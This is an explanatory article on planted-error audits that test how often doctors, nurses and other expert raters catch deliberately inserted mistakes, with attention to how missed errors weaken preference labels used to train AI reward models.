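# Planted-error audits of expert raters in medicine, law and science

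## What is a planted-error audit, and why test experts with one?

A planted-error audit tests people who check or rate texts. An auditor puts a mistake into a text on purpose, gives the text to reviewers, and counts how many report it. Researchers have long used the method in hospitals and at scientific journals. It now matters to AI developers too, because they pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to rate the answers of language models (programs, such as ChatGPT, that write text) and then train new models on those ratings.

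In an invented example, a parent asks a language model how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The model's answer gives 300 mg, a normal dose. An auditor copies the answer and changes only the dose, to 3,000 mg. A doctor then reads both versions and says which is better.

The tenfold dose is a *planted error*, a mistake that somebody inserted deliberately and whose place and nature the auditor knows. The model's original answer is the *host text*. Unaltered, it also serves as a *clean control*, a text with no planted error, which shows how often doctors raise a false alarm. A clean control may still contain a *natural error*, one that nobody intended and that the auditor may not know about. For example, the model may have got the interval between doses wrong, in which case both versions contain that mistake. If 100 doctors read the version with the tenfold dose and 40 report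 the overdose, the *catch rate* is 40%.

Picking the right answer is weaker evidence than reporting the overdose, since a random guess would be right half the time. The example is also easier than real rating work. A single zero is easy to spot when it is the only difference between two texts, whereas two answers from separate runs of a model usually differ in nearly every sentence.

### Preference labels and reward models

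The doctor's choice is a *preference label*, a record that a rater judged one of two answers better. Developers use such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second AI model, called the *reward model*, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then tunes the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model replaces the human raters in that last stage, and it has had no chance to learn anything they overlooked.

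The mathematics is short. A reward model gives each answer a number, $r$. In the usual version (the Bradley–Terry model) the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the labels. If a share $p$ of raters chose A, the best-fitting difference is $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

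In the paracetamol example, suppose 40% of doctors catch the overdose and choose the correct answer, while the other 60% see no difference and choose at random. Then 70% of the labels favour the correct answer, and the reward model learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, which is a smaller gap than one would want when the error is a tenfold overdose.

If the answer with the overdose is also the better written of the two, the 60% of doctors who missed the overdose have a reason to prefer it. If they all do, the gap becomes $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, about −0.41, and the reward model scores the answer with the overdose higher. Hiring more doctors of the same kind doesn't help, because more labels only make the estimate of −0.41 more precise.

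In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed the votes of more than 736 clinicians who chose between pairs of AI answers and also scored each answer for accuracy and harmlessness. In 39.0% of about 5,200 votes, the clinician had scored the chosen answer no higher on accuracy than the rejected one. Nearly all of these were ties, and the chosen answer scored lower in only 2.1% of votes. A tie is not a problem if both answers were correct, but something other than accuracy then has to decide the vote. Style may play that role, since length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did.

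The same clinicians who cast the votes also scored the answers for accuracy. A clinician who overlooks an overdose will score both answers as accurate, and the resulting tie will look the same in the data as a tie between two accurate answers.

### Why developers hire experts, and why nobody can mark their work

A computer can run a piece of code and check whether it works, so a model can learn programming by trial and error, without an expert. Most professional work has no such test. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a Verge and New York Magazine report on the people who produce training data, gives the example of financial analysis, whose quality no objective check can establish. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like and judge answers against it. One supplier, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors a total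 of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

A developer hires a cardiologist to answer questions its own staff can't, so its staff can't mark the cardiologist's work either. Nobody has an answer key, and if one existed, the developer could train on it instead of paying the cardiologist.

The obvious remedy is to ask a second expert, but the two often disagree. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 answer pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers (ordinary people paid by the task) and two screened experts. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be taste, since people can reasonably prefer either of two decent answers. But when a question has a right answer, disagreement shows that at least one expert is wrong without showing which.

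### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers and researchers rely on agreement between raters as the main sign of good labels, mostly because they can measure it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) finds that annotation projects rarely consider *content validity*, meaning whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out that a team of annotators can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception.

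Two doctors can agree equally often whether they catch most overdoses or miss most of them. If each doctor has a chance $c$ of catching the overdose, independently of the others, two doctors give the same verdict when both catch it or both miss it, which happens with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$. This is 82% whether each doctor catches 90% of overdoses or only 10%. Agreement among the doctors who catch only 10% rises above 82% if they miss the same things for the same reasons.

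They plausibly do. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers mark factual errors in AI answers. The crowdworkers agreed reasonably well, at 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect. In a follow-up experiment the researchers checked 300 answers themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had reported. The shortfall grew when the answer had an assertive tone. Tone works on every reader of an answer at once, so it can push a whole panel towards the same miss. (These were crowdworkers, and the researchers' own checking served as the standard, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a panel of cardiologists.)

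Agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that experts are right either. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long research reports, three annotators with PhDs ranked the reports separately and then discussed the cases where they differed. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%, but the same rise could have come from correcting real mistakes or from deferring to the most confident annotator.

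The same problem appears in MultiPref. Jha selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On 9.2% of those pairs, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. If one answer in such a pair was truly better, either both experts or both crowdworkers were wrong.

The most direct evidence comes from ChatGPT's training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor reviewed such answers unaided, they rated them poor only 6% of the time. The researchers then trained an AI critic, a model that writes comments on possible faults, and took the "flawless" answers in which it flagged a problem. Contractors who saw the critic's comments substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases.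 The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and its comments can lead a reviewer to accept a fault that isn't there. Still, some of the original agreement probably arose because both contractors missed a fault.

### What planting an error solves

An auditor who plants an error knows for certain that it is there. In the paracetamol example, the auditor knows that the copy says 3,000 mg where it should say 300 mg. Nobody needs to know whether the rest of the answer is good, or what the ideal answer would be. A doctor who passes the copy has missed an error, even if every colleague passed it too.

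The method also works on topics where no complete answer key could exist. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took 1,858 designs for machine-learning experiments from published papers and made a copy of each with a single flaw added, such as test data that leaks into training. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. It is very hard to judge whether an experiment is sound in every respect, but that isn't necessary to know which version is worse. The original may have weaknesses of its own, and the copy has those same weaknesses plus the planted flaw.

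McAleese and colleagues had a similar reason for planting bugs in code. Contractors judging free-form critiques of a program struggled to confirm obscure complaints and to notice what a critique had left out. So the researchers paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in review, which gave the judges something definite to look for. Other contractors, from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the edited code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. They caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI critics did. Measuring agreement between the contractors would not have revealed this, because contractors who overlook the same bug agree with each other.

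The certainty depends on the planted error really being an error. A tenfold dose leaves little room for argument, but a flaw in a research design is more open to dispute. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning inspect a sample of their pairs, and an estimated 86% contained a real and consequential flaw. In most of the rejected cases, the inspectors agreed that the edit had changed the method but saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. For *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers with errors inserted by AI models, annotators accepted 90% of one model's errors and 97% of another's. An auditor who doesn't check the planted errors will sometimes record an expert's sound judgement as a miss.

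Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran one of the few recent planted-error audits of human experts. Twelve people with teaching experience rated teaching videos, then saw an AI system's scores for the same videos and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had falsified 34 of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, but discarded 8 of these because they judged them not clearly wrong. The raters had been told that the system could make mistakes, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores. In comparisons between a falsified score and a sound one, the raters agreed more with the sound one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better than chance but were far from reliable. The study was small, with 12 videos and 26 usable planted errors.

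### What the evidence has to answer

A developer deciding whether to trust expert labels needs to know how often experts catch planted errors, and the rate may differ a good deal between a wrong dose, an invented court case and a false step in a proof. The developer also needs to know whether experts catch more errors than laypeople do, since otherwise paying for experts does very little to improve error detection. Finally, the developer needs to know whether the result carries over to natural errors, which are the ones that do the damage. It may not, because planted errors can differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant were more severe, and harder to catch, than the natural bugs that reviewers had already found in ChatGPT's code.

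Most of the evidence on these questions comes from journal peer review, clinical safety research and proofreading studies. The people in those studies mostly read one document at a time, and their job was often to find faults. A preference rater compares two answers and may have no particular reason to suspect either, so catch rates from peer review could easily overstate how many errors the rater would catch.

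Very little of this evidence comes from preference labelling itself. The OpenAI contractors missed the planted bugs while writing code reviews, and the Taiwanese raters were checking scores. Many newer collections of planted errors exist to test AI models, and people mainly confirm that the errors are real. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating their inspectors' results as a measure of human skill, since the inspectors knew that one design in every pair was flawed. *MEDEC* (2024), a collection of clinical notes for testing error detection, is more useful here because two doctors did the same task as the AI models. The doctors did better than that year's models, though their results also differed from each other.

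## How is such an audit built and scored?

*Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better documented sets of planted errors. Radiologists in Bonn built it to test whether AI models could proofread radiologists' written reports on scans. They planted 397 errors in 100 of 120 reports and left the other 20 unchanged. An audit of doctors could use the same reports, and most of the decisions made in preparing them come up in any audit.

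### Choosing the host texts

A host text should read like a real document and contain no errors except the planted ones. Four board-certified radiologists wrote the Bonn reports, 30 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, modelling them on real reports from the hospital's database. Three readers then searched the texts for unintended errors and settled their differences by discussion. If an unintended error were overlooked, a rater who reported it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

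Published papers seem convenient for planting errors because reviewers have already checked them, but raters can look up the originals. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted errors in three published medical trials and sent them to reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers removed the authors' names and changed the titles and locations, but some reviewers still found the originals. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers were good because a journal had published them, while others realised that somebody had tampered with the text and looked harder.

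Reviewers may miss an error outside their own field because they lack the background. Schroter and colleagues therefore chose trials about medical records and communication, which concern every branch of medicine.

Raters cannot look up the original of an unpublished AI answer, but nobody has reviewed that answer either, so the auditor must do all the checking.

### Writing the errors and confirming them

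A trainee radiologist planted the Bonn errors, which were of five types: typing or speech-recognition slips, wrong numbers or units, contradictions between the findings and the closing summary, words missing from or added to the summary, and misinterpretations. The board-certified radiologists then reviewed the altered reports and kept or removed each error by consensus, leaving two to seven per report.

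In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four copies of each of 256 radiology reports and inserted one error into each copy, using a different category of error for each of the four. This produced 1,024 flawed reports.

| Category | Original | Altered copy | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomy | Lesion in the right frontal lobe | Lesion in the left frontal lobe | A surgeon could operate on the wrong side |
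| Physical impossibility | Calcifications in the pineal gland | Metal calcifications | Any radiologist should recognise it as impossible |
| Diagnostic inconsistency | Cancer stable under treatment | Cancer progressing | The summary contradicts the findings |
| Inappropriate recommendation | No follow-up necessary | Urgent scan of the lung arteries | The patient has a needless scan |

Because all four copies come from the same report, a difference in catch rate between two categories can't be due to one category having easier reports. But the design doesn't guarantee that every error can be detected. If a report mentions the side of a lesion only once, nobody can tell from the text alone that "left" should be "right". Two further radiologists independently confirmed that each error was plausible and could harm a patient, and the researchers took this check to show that the errors were also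 detectable.

Some auditors use an outside standard to define an error. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* planted ten errors per paper by breaking published guidelines for reporting studies. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *MedErrBench* mostly from medical exam questions. They wrote up each case twice, once with the right answer in the text and once with a wrong option, so the exam's answer key determined which version was flawed.

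Experts still need to check the items in an audit that has an answer key. When clinicians reviewed the Arabic part of MedErrBench, they found problems in about 12% of the items, including outdated procedures and clinically inappropriate corrections. Two clinicians who reviewed the Chinese part found problems in 5% and 6.5% of the items, most often in how the text expressed units of measurement.

Errors need a severity label as well as a type, because errors of the same type can have very different effects. A tenfold overdose and a misplaced decimal in a patient's height, for example, are both wrong numbers. Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. An audit could use the definitions in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, a study of published corrections. It classes an error as major if it affects a study's conclusions,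 and as minor if it affects the analysis or interpretation of an outcome but not the conclusions. For a medical answer, the equivalent test might be whether the error would change what the patient does. MedErrBench sorts its errors into ten types but doesn't label their severity, so its total score can't distinguish raters who miss dangerous errors from raters who miss harmless ones.

The auditor also has to decide how many errors to put in each text. Several errors per text give more data per hour of a doctor's time, but one error can keep the doctor from reporting another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of how people search images, cites a radiology study in which failures to recognise an abnormality rose by 20% when an image held several abnormalities instead of one. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper may also stop listing flaws.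 Planting one error per text avoids both problems.

### Clean controls and the definition of a catch

A rater can achieve a high catch rate by objecting to everything. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues scored only the altered reports, so a reader who called every report flawed would have had a perfect detection score. The 256 originals could have served as clean controls, as the 20 untouched reports in the Bonn set did.

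The auditor then needs a rule for what counts as a false alarm. In one Bonn report, an AI model proposed rewriting the size of a kidney stone in centimetres to match the rest of the text. Salam and colleagues treated this as a suggested improvement and did not count it as a false alarm. Their rule is sensible, but a stricter auditor could have counted the comment, so the auditor has to set the rule before anyone sees the responses.

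The audit also needs a firm rule for what counts as a catch. Suppose a doctor reads an answer with a planted paracetamol overdose and writes "dosing should be checked". A scorer who knows where the error is will be tempted to count that as a catch, though the doctor might write it about any answer that mentions a drug. A firm rule might require the doctor to name the dose and say that it is too high. Ma and colleagues score separately whether the reader calls the text flawed, locates the error, and corrects it.

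Good scorers work separately and without knowing who wrote each review. In the BMJ trial, two researchers working this way counted the major errors each review had caught. Their counts agreed at 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while pairs of editors who rated the general quality of the same reviews agreed at only 0.65. Counting known errors is much more reliable than rating quality, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

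### Primed and unprimed review

How many errors raters catch depends heavily on whether they are looking for them. In *primed review*, the auditor tells raters to search for errors. In *unprimed review*, the auditor gives raters another task or asks them only to judge the text in general.

Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 doctors four radiology reports each and asked them to describe any abnormalities, with three minutes per report. One of the four reports contained a sentence that did not belong. For half the doctors, it was a line from the television series Doctor Who telling the reader not to blink, and 75% of them reported it. For the other half, it said the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, a finding that comes from a bedside examination, not a body scan. Only 22% reported that one. People who helped pilot the study found the inserted text readily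 when they knew to look for it.

The pupil sentence was out of place but harmless, so the figure of 22% doesn't carry over to dangerous errors. But the effect of priming also appears with real disease. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found lesions in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

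Many audits fall between the primed and unprimed conditions. The BMJ reviewers knew their papers were part of a study, and peer reviewers look for faults anyway. Preference raters are closer to the unprimed condition. An audit that tells them to look for errors measures how well they can find errors when they try, but developers train on their ordinary ratings.

Unprimed review is also hard to repeat. Hults and colleagues criticise a study that hid a picture of a gorilla in three X-rays, because anyone who spotted the first gorilla would have been looking for the others. A rater who notices one absurd dose will probably check the doses in the next answer. An auditor who wants unprimed results can therefore plant only a few errors per rater, scattered among plenty of ordinary work.

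### What a miss can mean

A rater who doesn't report an error may have failed to notice it, noticed it but not written it down, or noticed it and thought it unimportant. The catch rate is the same in all three cases.

Eye tracking can separate some of the reasons for a miss. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for small growths. In about 30% of misses, the radiologist never looked at the growth. In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers took as a failure to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer and still decided wrongly. The 0.6-second cut-off is rather arbitrary, but the radiologists had clearly looked at many of the growths they missed.

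*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a similar result from a version of the gorilla experiment. 20 of 24 radiologists did not report a gorilla in a CT scan, although 12 of them had looked straight at it.

Raters can also leave an error unreported out of politeness or because they are focused on other things. Kates and colleagues never asked the doctors directly whether they had seen the odd sentence, and they concede that some may have noticed it without mentioning it. One doctor who did respond wrote only "ha, ha, ha" and drew a smiley face. Kanu Okike ran a trial in which 119 reviewers read an invented surgical paper with five planted errors and failed to report most of them. In a 2016 Retraction Watch interview, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, Okike said that the errors were deliberately subtle and that reviewers may have been concentrating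 on larger issues.

After the ratings are in, the auditor can point to the altered passage and ask whether the rater noticed the error and how much it matters. These questions have to come last because they alert raters to the planted errors. Some raters will claim to have noticed errors they missed, but the answers are still useful because the remedies differ. Raters who missed the error may need more time or better tools, while those who noticed it but didn't report it may only need a box for it on the form. If they thought the error unimportant, they may be right, and the auditor may have planted a poor error.

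### Separating a good eye from a suspicious one

Raters differ in how well they can tell flawed texts from sound ones and in how readily they object to anything. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It assumes that every text arouses some suspicion in the rater, who flags the text if the suspicion passes a threshold. For each kind of text, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for sound texts and d′ (read "d-prime") for flawed ones. A rater with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds apart, and a higher d′ means the rater distinguishes them better.

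Nobody can observe suspicion, but the catch rate $H$ and the false alarm rate $F$ are enough to work out d′. Let $z(p)$ be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area below it, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.75) \approx 0.67$. If the threshold is $k$, clean texts pass it at the rate $F$, which means that $k = -z(F)$. Flawed texts pass it at the rate $H$, which means that $k - d' = -z(H)$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

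$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The *criterion*, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A positive criterion means that the rater is reluctant to flag texts, and a negative one means that the rater flags them readily.

Suppose two raters each read 40 flawed and 40 clean texts.

| | Catches | False alarms | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | d′ | Criterion |
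|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Rater B | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

Rater B catches six more errors than A, but does so by flagging more than half of the clean texts, and is worse at telling texts with errors from clean ones. If A became as willing to flag texts as B, and so raised the same 24 false alarms, the formula predicts that A would catch about 38 of the 40 errors.

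The threshold doesn't matter when a rater compares two answers, because the rater has to pick one. If the answers differ only in the planted error, the chance of picking the correct one is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d'/\sqrt{2}$, which is 83% for A and 77% for B. If the developer had counted only catches, it would have hired B for preference labels, even though A is better at them.

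A rater with no false alarms has an infinite d′, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the counts of catches and false alarms, and 1 to the totals of flawed and clean texts. The catch rate and the false alarm rate must also refer to the same unit. The Bonn rates can't be used as they stand, because the catch rate is per error and the false alarm rate is per report. The theory also assumes that suspicion varies as much among flawed texts as among clean ones, which is doubtful when the planted errors range from a typing slip to a lethal dose.

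The estimates are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. With 40 texts of each kind, the difference of 0.32 between A and B has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.45, so B could easily be the better rater.

### Errors are a sample too

Recruiting more raters makes an audit's result more precise only up to a point, because the planted errors are a small sample of all the errors that could have been planted.

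Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In the study by Kates and colleagues, the catch rate ranged from 22% to 75% depending on the sentence chosen. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the BMJ trial, found that reviewers caught biased randomisation (an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments) more often than any other flaw in all three papers. An audit that planted mostly flaws of that kind would make the same reviewers look better.

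Suppose that the average catch rate over all possible errors is 50%, and that the rates for single errors vary around it with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If an auditor plants $m$ errors and shows each of them to $n$ equally able raters, the standard error of the measured catch rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2}{m} + \frac{0.1875}{mn}}$$

The first term comes from the choice of errors and the second from chance in the raters' responses. Adding raters shrinks only the second term. With 4 errors and 1,000 raters, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily be 30% or 70%. With 40 errors and 10 raters, it is 4.5 points, and the raters do a tenth as much work in total.

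Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish stochastic errors, which happen at random, from deterministic ones, which happen every time a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. If nearly everybody overlooks a planted error, additional raters will probably overlook it too, and the auditor will learn nothing new from testing them.

Many well-known audits used few errors and many reviewers. Okike's trial, for example, had five errors and 119 reviewers. This design was reasonable for comparing reviewers who saw the authors' names with reviewers who didn't, because both groups faced the same five errors. It is much less reliable for estimating how many errors reviewers catch in general.

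An auditor can plant 40 errors across a panel's work and show each rater only one or two, which does little to prime them to look for errors. But one or two errors give almost no information about an individual rater's d′. An audit of a panel's everyday work therefore needs a different design from a test for choosing individual raters.

### The ethics of deceiving reviewers

Unprimed review usually involves some deception of the reviewers, who are often unpaid volunteers. In *Peer review*, Martyn (2011) imagines a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor who has planted eight errors in a paper and sent it to 400 reviewers. A few feel tricked and write angry letters. The dialogue is fiction, but it cites a real trial that Martyn co-authored.

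Asking for full consent avoids the deception but changes who takes part. Schroter and colleagues asked for consent, and 48% of eligible reviewers agreed. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had caught an average of 2.11 of its nine major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. An audit of willing participants will therefore tend to overstate how well the profession catches errors.

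One compromise is to warn raters that a test may come without saying when. Science News' *Journal bias* reports on a trial in which researchers told reviewers at two surgical journals that they might receive a test paper during the year. Reviewers could opt out, which was fair because a review can take hours. The paper arrived with nothing marking it as a test.

Okike's trial also let reviewers opt out, with the approval of an ethics committee. According to its public record, University of Washington's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, the researchers worried that a reviewer might believe an invented result and act on it, so they picked a topic that nobody could put into practice straight away, a way of training operating-room teams. The earlier trial had used an invented comparison of antibiotic treatments, which surgeons could have acted on the next day. Okike's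 team told the reviewers afterwards which paper was fake. They also chose not to register the trial in advance, in case reviewers came across the entry. That protected the deception but removed a standard safeguard against changing the analysis later. A registration sealed until the trial ends would avoid this conflict.

Kates and colleagues gave their doctors a false reason for the study, again with a committee's approval. They explained the deception as soon as the doctors had finished, and anyone who objected could withdraw by keeping the answer sheet. The answers were anonymous, which matters when a missed error could embarrass a doctor in front of an employer.

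None of these audits put an error where it could reach a patient. The doctors in the study by Kates and colleagues read paper reports at a teaching conference, and the Bonn errors were in rewritten reports that were not part of any patient's file. Planting an error in a live medical record would be a more realistic test, but any missed error could harm a patient, so the auditor would have to be certain of intercepting it in time. Preference labelling carries a milder version of this risk. A developer who audits raters during their normal work has to remove the altered answers before training, or the reward model will learn from every planted error that the raters preferred.

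## How often do doctors, nurses and pharmacists catch planted errors?

Clinicians have caught between 9% and 100% of planted errors, and both figures come from one simulation in which nurses prepared drugs for a patient with sepsis. The kind of error explains much of that range, but the clinician's task also matters. People whose job is to check for errors usually catch well over half of the planted ones, while doctors answering patients' messages with AI-written drafts caught about a third.

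### Proofreading radiology reports

For *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), Gertz and colleagues collected 200 reports at University Hospital Cologne and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. Physician's Weekly's *GPT IDs errors in reports with same accuracy as radiologists* (2024) lists five types of error: omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and "other". Six radiologists and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, searched the reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review by Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, attending physicians (who are fully qualified) and residents (who are still training) caught 80.0%, and GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

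The gap between the senior radiologists and the others is 14 errors out of 150. With only six readers, one unusually careful person could account for most of it, so the study is weak evidence that seniority helps.

The catch rate of 80% to 90% is high partly because several of the error categories need little medical judgement. An attentive reader can spot a misspelt word without seeing the scan, or notice that a cyst is in the left kidney in one sentence and the right kidney in the next. This probably helped GPT-4 too. When Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted only errors that could harm a patient, they concluded that the newer GPT-4.1 failed to detect them.

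The readers also had many errors to find, since half of the reports contained one. Yi and colleagues put the error rate in real radiology reports at 3% to 5%, or roughly one report in 25. A radiologist has more reason to keep looking after finding a mistake in every other report than after reading 20 clean ones. Test sets of mammograms have the same weakness, because they contain far more cancers than a screening clinic sees.

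The readers were not rushing either. Gertz told AuntMinnie, in *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, that even the fastest radiologist averaged 25 seconds per report, compared with 3.5 seconds for GPT-4. Twenty-five seconds is reasonable for a short document when proofreading is the only task.

### Finding wrong diagnoses and treatments in clinical notes

Noticing a wrong diagnosis takes more medical knowledge than noticing the wrong side of the body. In *MEDEC*, each clinical note is either correct or contains exactly one error, which may be a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or infecting organism. Some of the notes came from real hospital records, and medical students planted the errors in those. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other passages in the note, so a careful reader could always find evidence against it.

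Two doctors read 569 of the notes. They decided whether each note contained an error, pointed to any faulty sentence and wrote a correction. Doctor 1 correctly judged whether there was an error in 79.6% of notes, and Doctor 2 in 71.6%.

Those figures mix two abilities, catching errors and leaving clean notes alone. They can be separated, because 51.3% of the notes in the full test set contained an error. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, the overall accuracy is

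$$A = 0.513\,H + 0.487\,(1 - F)$$

*MEDEC* reports the catch rate for each type of error. $H$ is the average of those rates, weighted by how common each type is in the test set, and $F$ is calculated from $H$ using the equation. The table also shows the share of errors for which the reader pointed to the right sentence, and includes two AI models from 2024 for comparison.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Right sentence found |
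|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81% | 22% | 1.7 | 66% |
| Doctor 2 | 71% | 28% | 1.1 | 66% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 95% | 62% | 1.4 | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 63% | 22% | 1.1 | 54% |

The doctors' figures are approximate, since they assume that the notes the doctors read had the same mix of errors as the full set.

Doctor 1 flagged ten percentage points more of the flawed notes than Doctor 2, but the two doctors found the faulty sentence equally often. In nearly a fifth of the flawed notes that Doctor 1 flagged, Doctor 1 was objecting to something else in the note. This was most common in the real hospital notes, where Doctor 1 gave the right verdict on 76% but both the right verdict and the right sentence on only 42%. For Doctor 2 the figures were 77% and 71%.

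For example, one note describes a 50-year-old woman with anaemia, stomach pain, heartburn and a lump in her throat, and says she had a test for blood in her stool. The stool test is the planted error, because according to the exam question behind the note, the right next step was an endoscopy (an examination of the gullet and stomach with a camera). Doctor 2 passed the note as correct. Doctor 1 flagged it, but on the grounds that the woman needed a follow-up test after an earlier cervical biopsy. An auditor who asked only whether the note contained an error would credit Doctor 1 with catching the planted one. The planted error is also fairly mild, because a stool test is not an absurd test to order for a patient with anaemia, even if an examiner would want the endoscopy.

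The AI models differed from the doctors mainly in how readily they flagged notes. o1-preview caught nearly all the errors but also flagged most of the clean notes, so its overall accuracy was lower than both doctors'. But its d′, which measures how well a reader distinguishes flawed notes from clean ones apart from any tendency to flag, was between theirs. A hospital that wanted a second reader to refer suspicious notes to a human might have preferred o1-preview to Doctor 2, if someone had time to dismiss the false alarms.

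Newer systems have caught up with the doctors. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents judge each note separately and a third settle their disagreements. The best version gave the right verdict on 77.0% of the test set, between the two doctors' scores. It identified the right sentence, or correctly left a clean note alone, on 71.6%, compared with 65.9% and 66.8% for the doctors. On this second measure, the same underlying model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, reached only 31.8% when working alone. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a current system would probably beat both doctors.

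### Checking drugs

A nurse checks a drug before giving it, and for dangerous drugs many hospitals ask a second nurse to repeat the check. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested how much the second check helps. The trial randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to a single or a double check in a simulated sepsis case with two planted errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices gives the catch rates in its guide, *Independent Double Checks*.

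| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% |
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% |

The same nurses, in the same scenario, were several times better at catching the wrong vial than the wrong dose. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, attribute this to what a nurse has to do to notice each error. A nurse can catch the wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription. The wrong dose is in the prescription itself, so the two match, and the nurse has to know roughly what dose suits a patient of that weight and notice that the prescribed one doesn't.

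Pfeiffer and colleagues call the comparison a *check* and the use of one's own knowledge a *plausibility review*. They suspect that people find it hard to switch between the two. Comparing labels works best when the reader looks at every character and ignores the meaning, whereas judging a dose depends on thinking about what it means. They also note that the scenarios used different drugs, which may explain part of the difference.

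Catching the tenfold overdose of paracetamol would need a plausibility review, because nothing in the model's answer contradicts the 3,000 mg. A doctor has to know that a 20 kg child should take far less. The closest experiment is therefore the one in which a single check caught 9% of wrong doses. The comparison is rough, because a tenfold error is more obvious than most and doctors prescribe doses while nurses mainly give them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a doctor would notice a dangerous dose.

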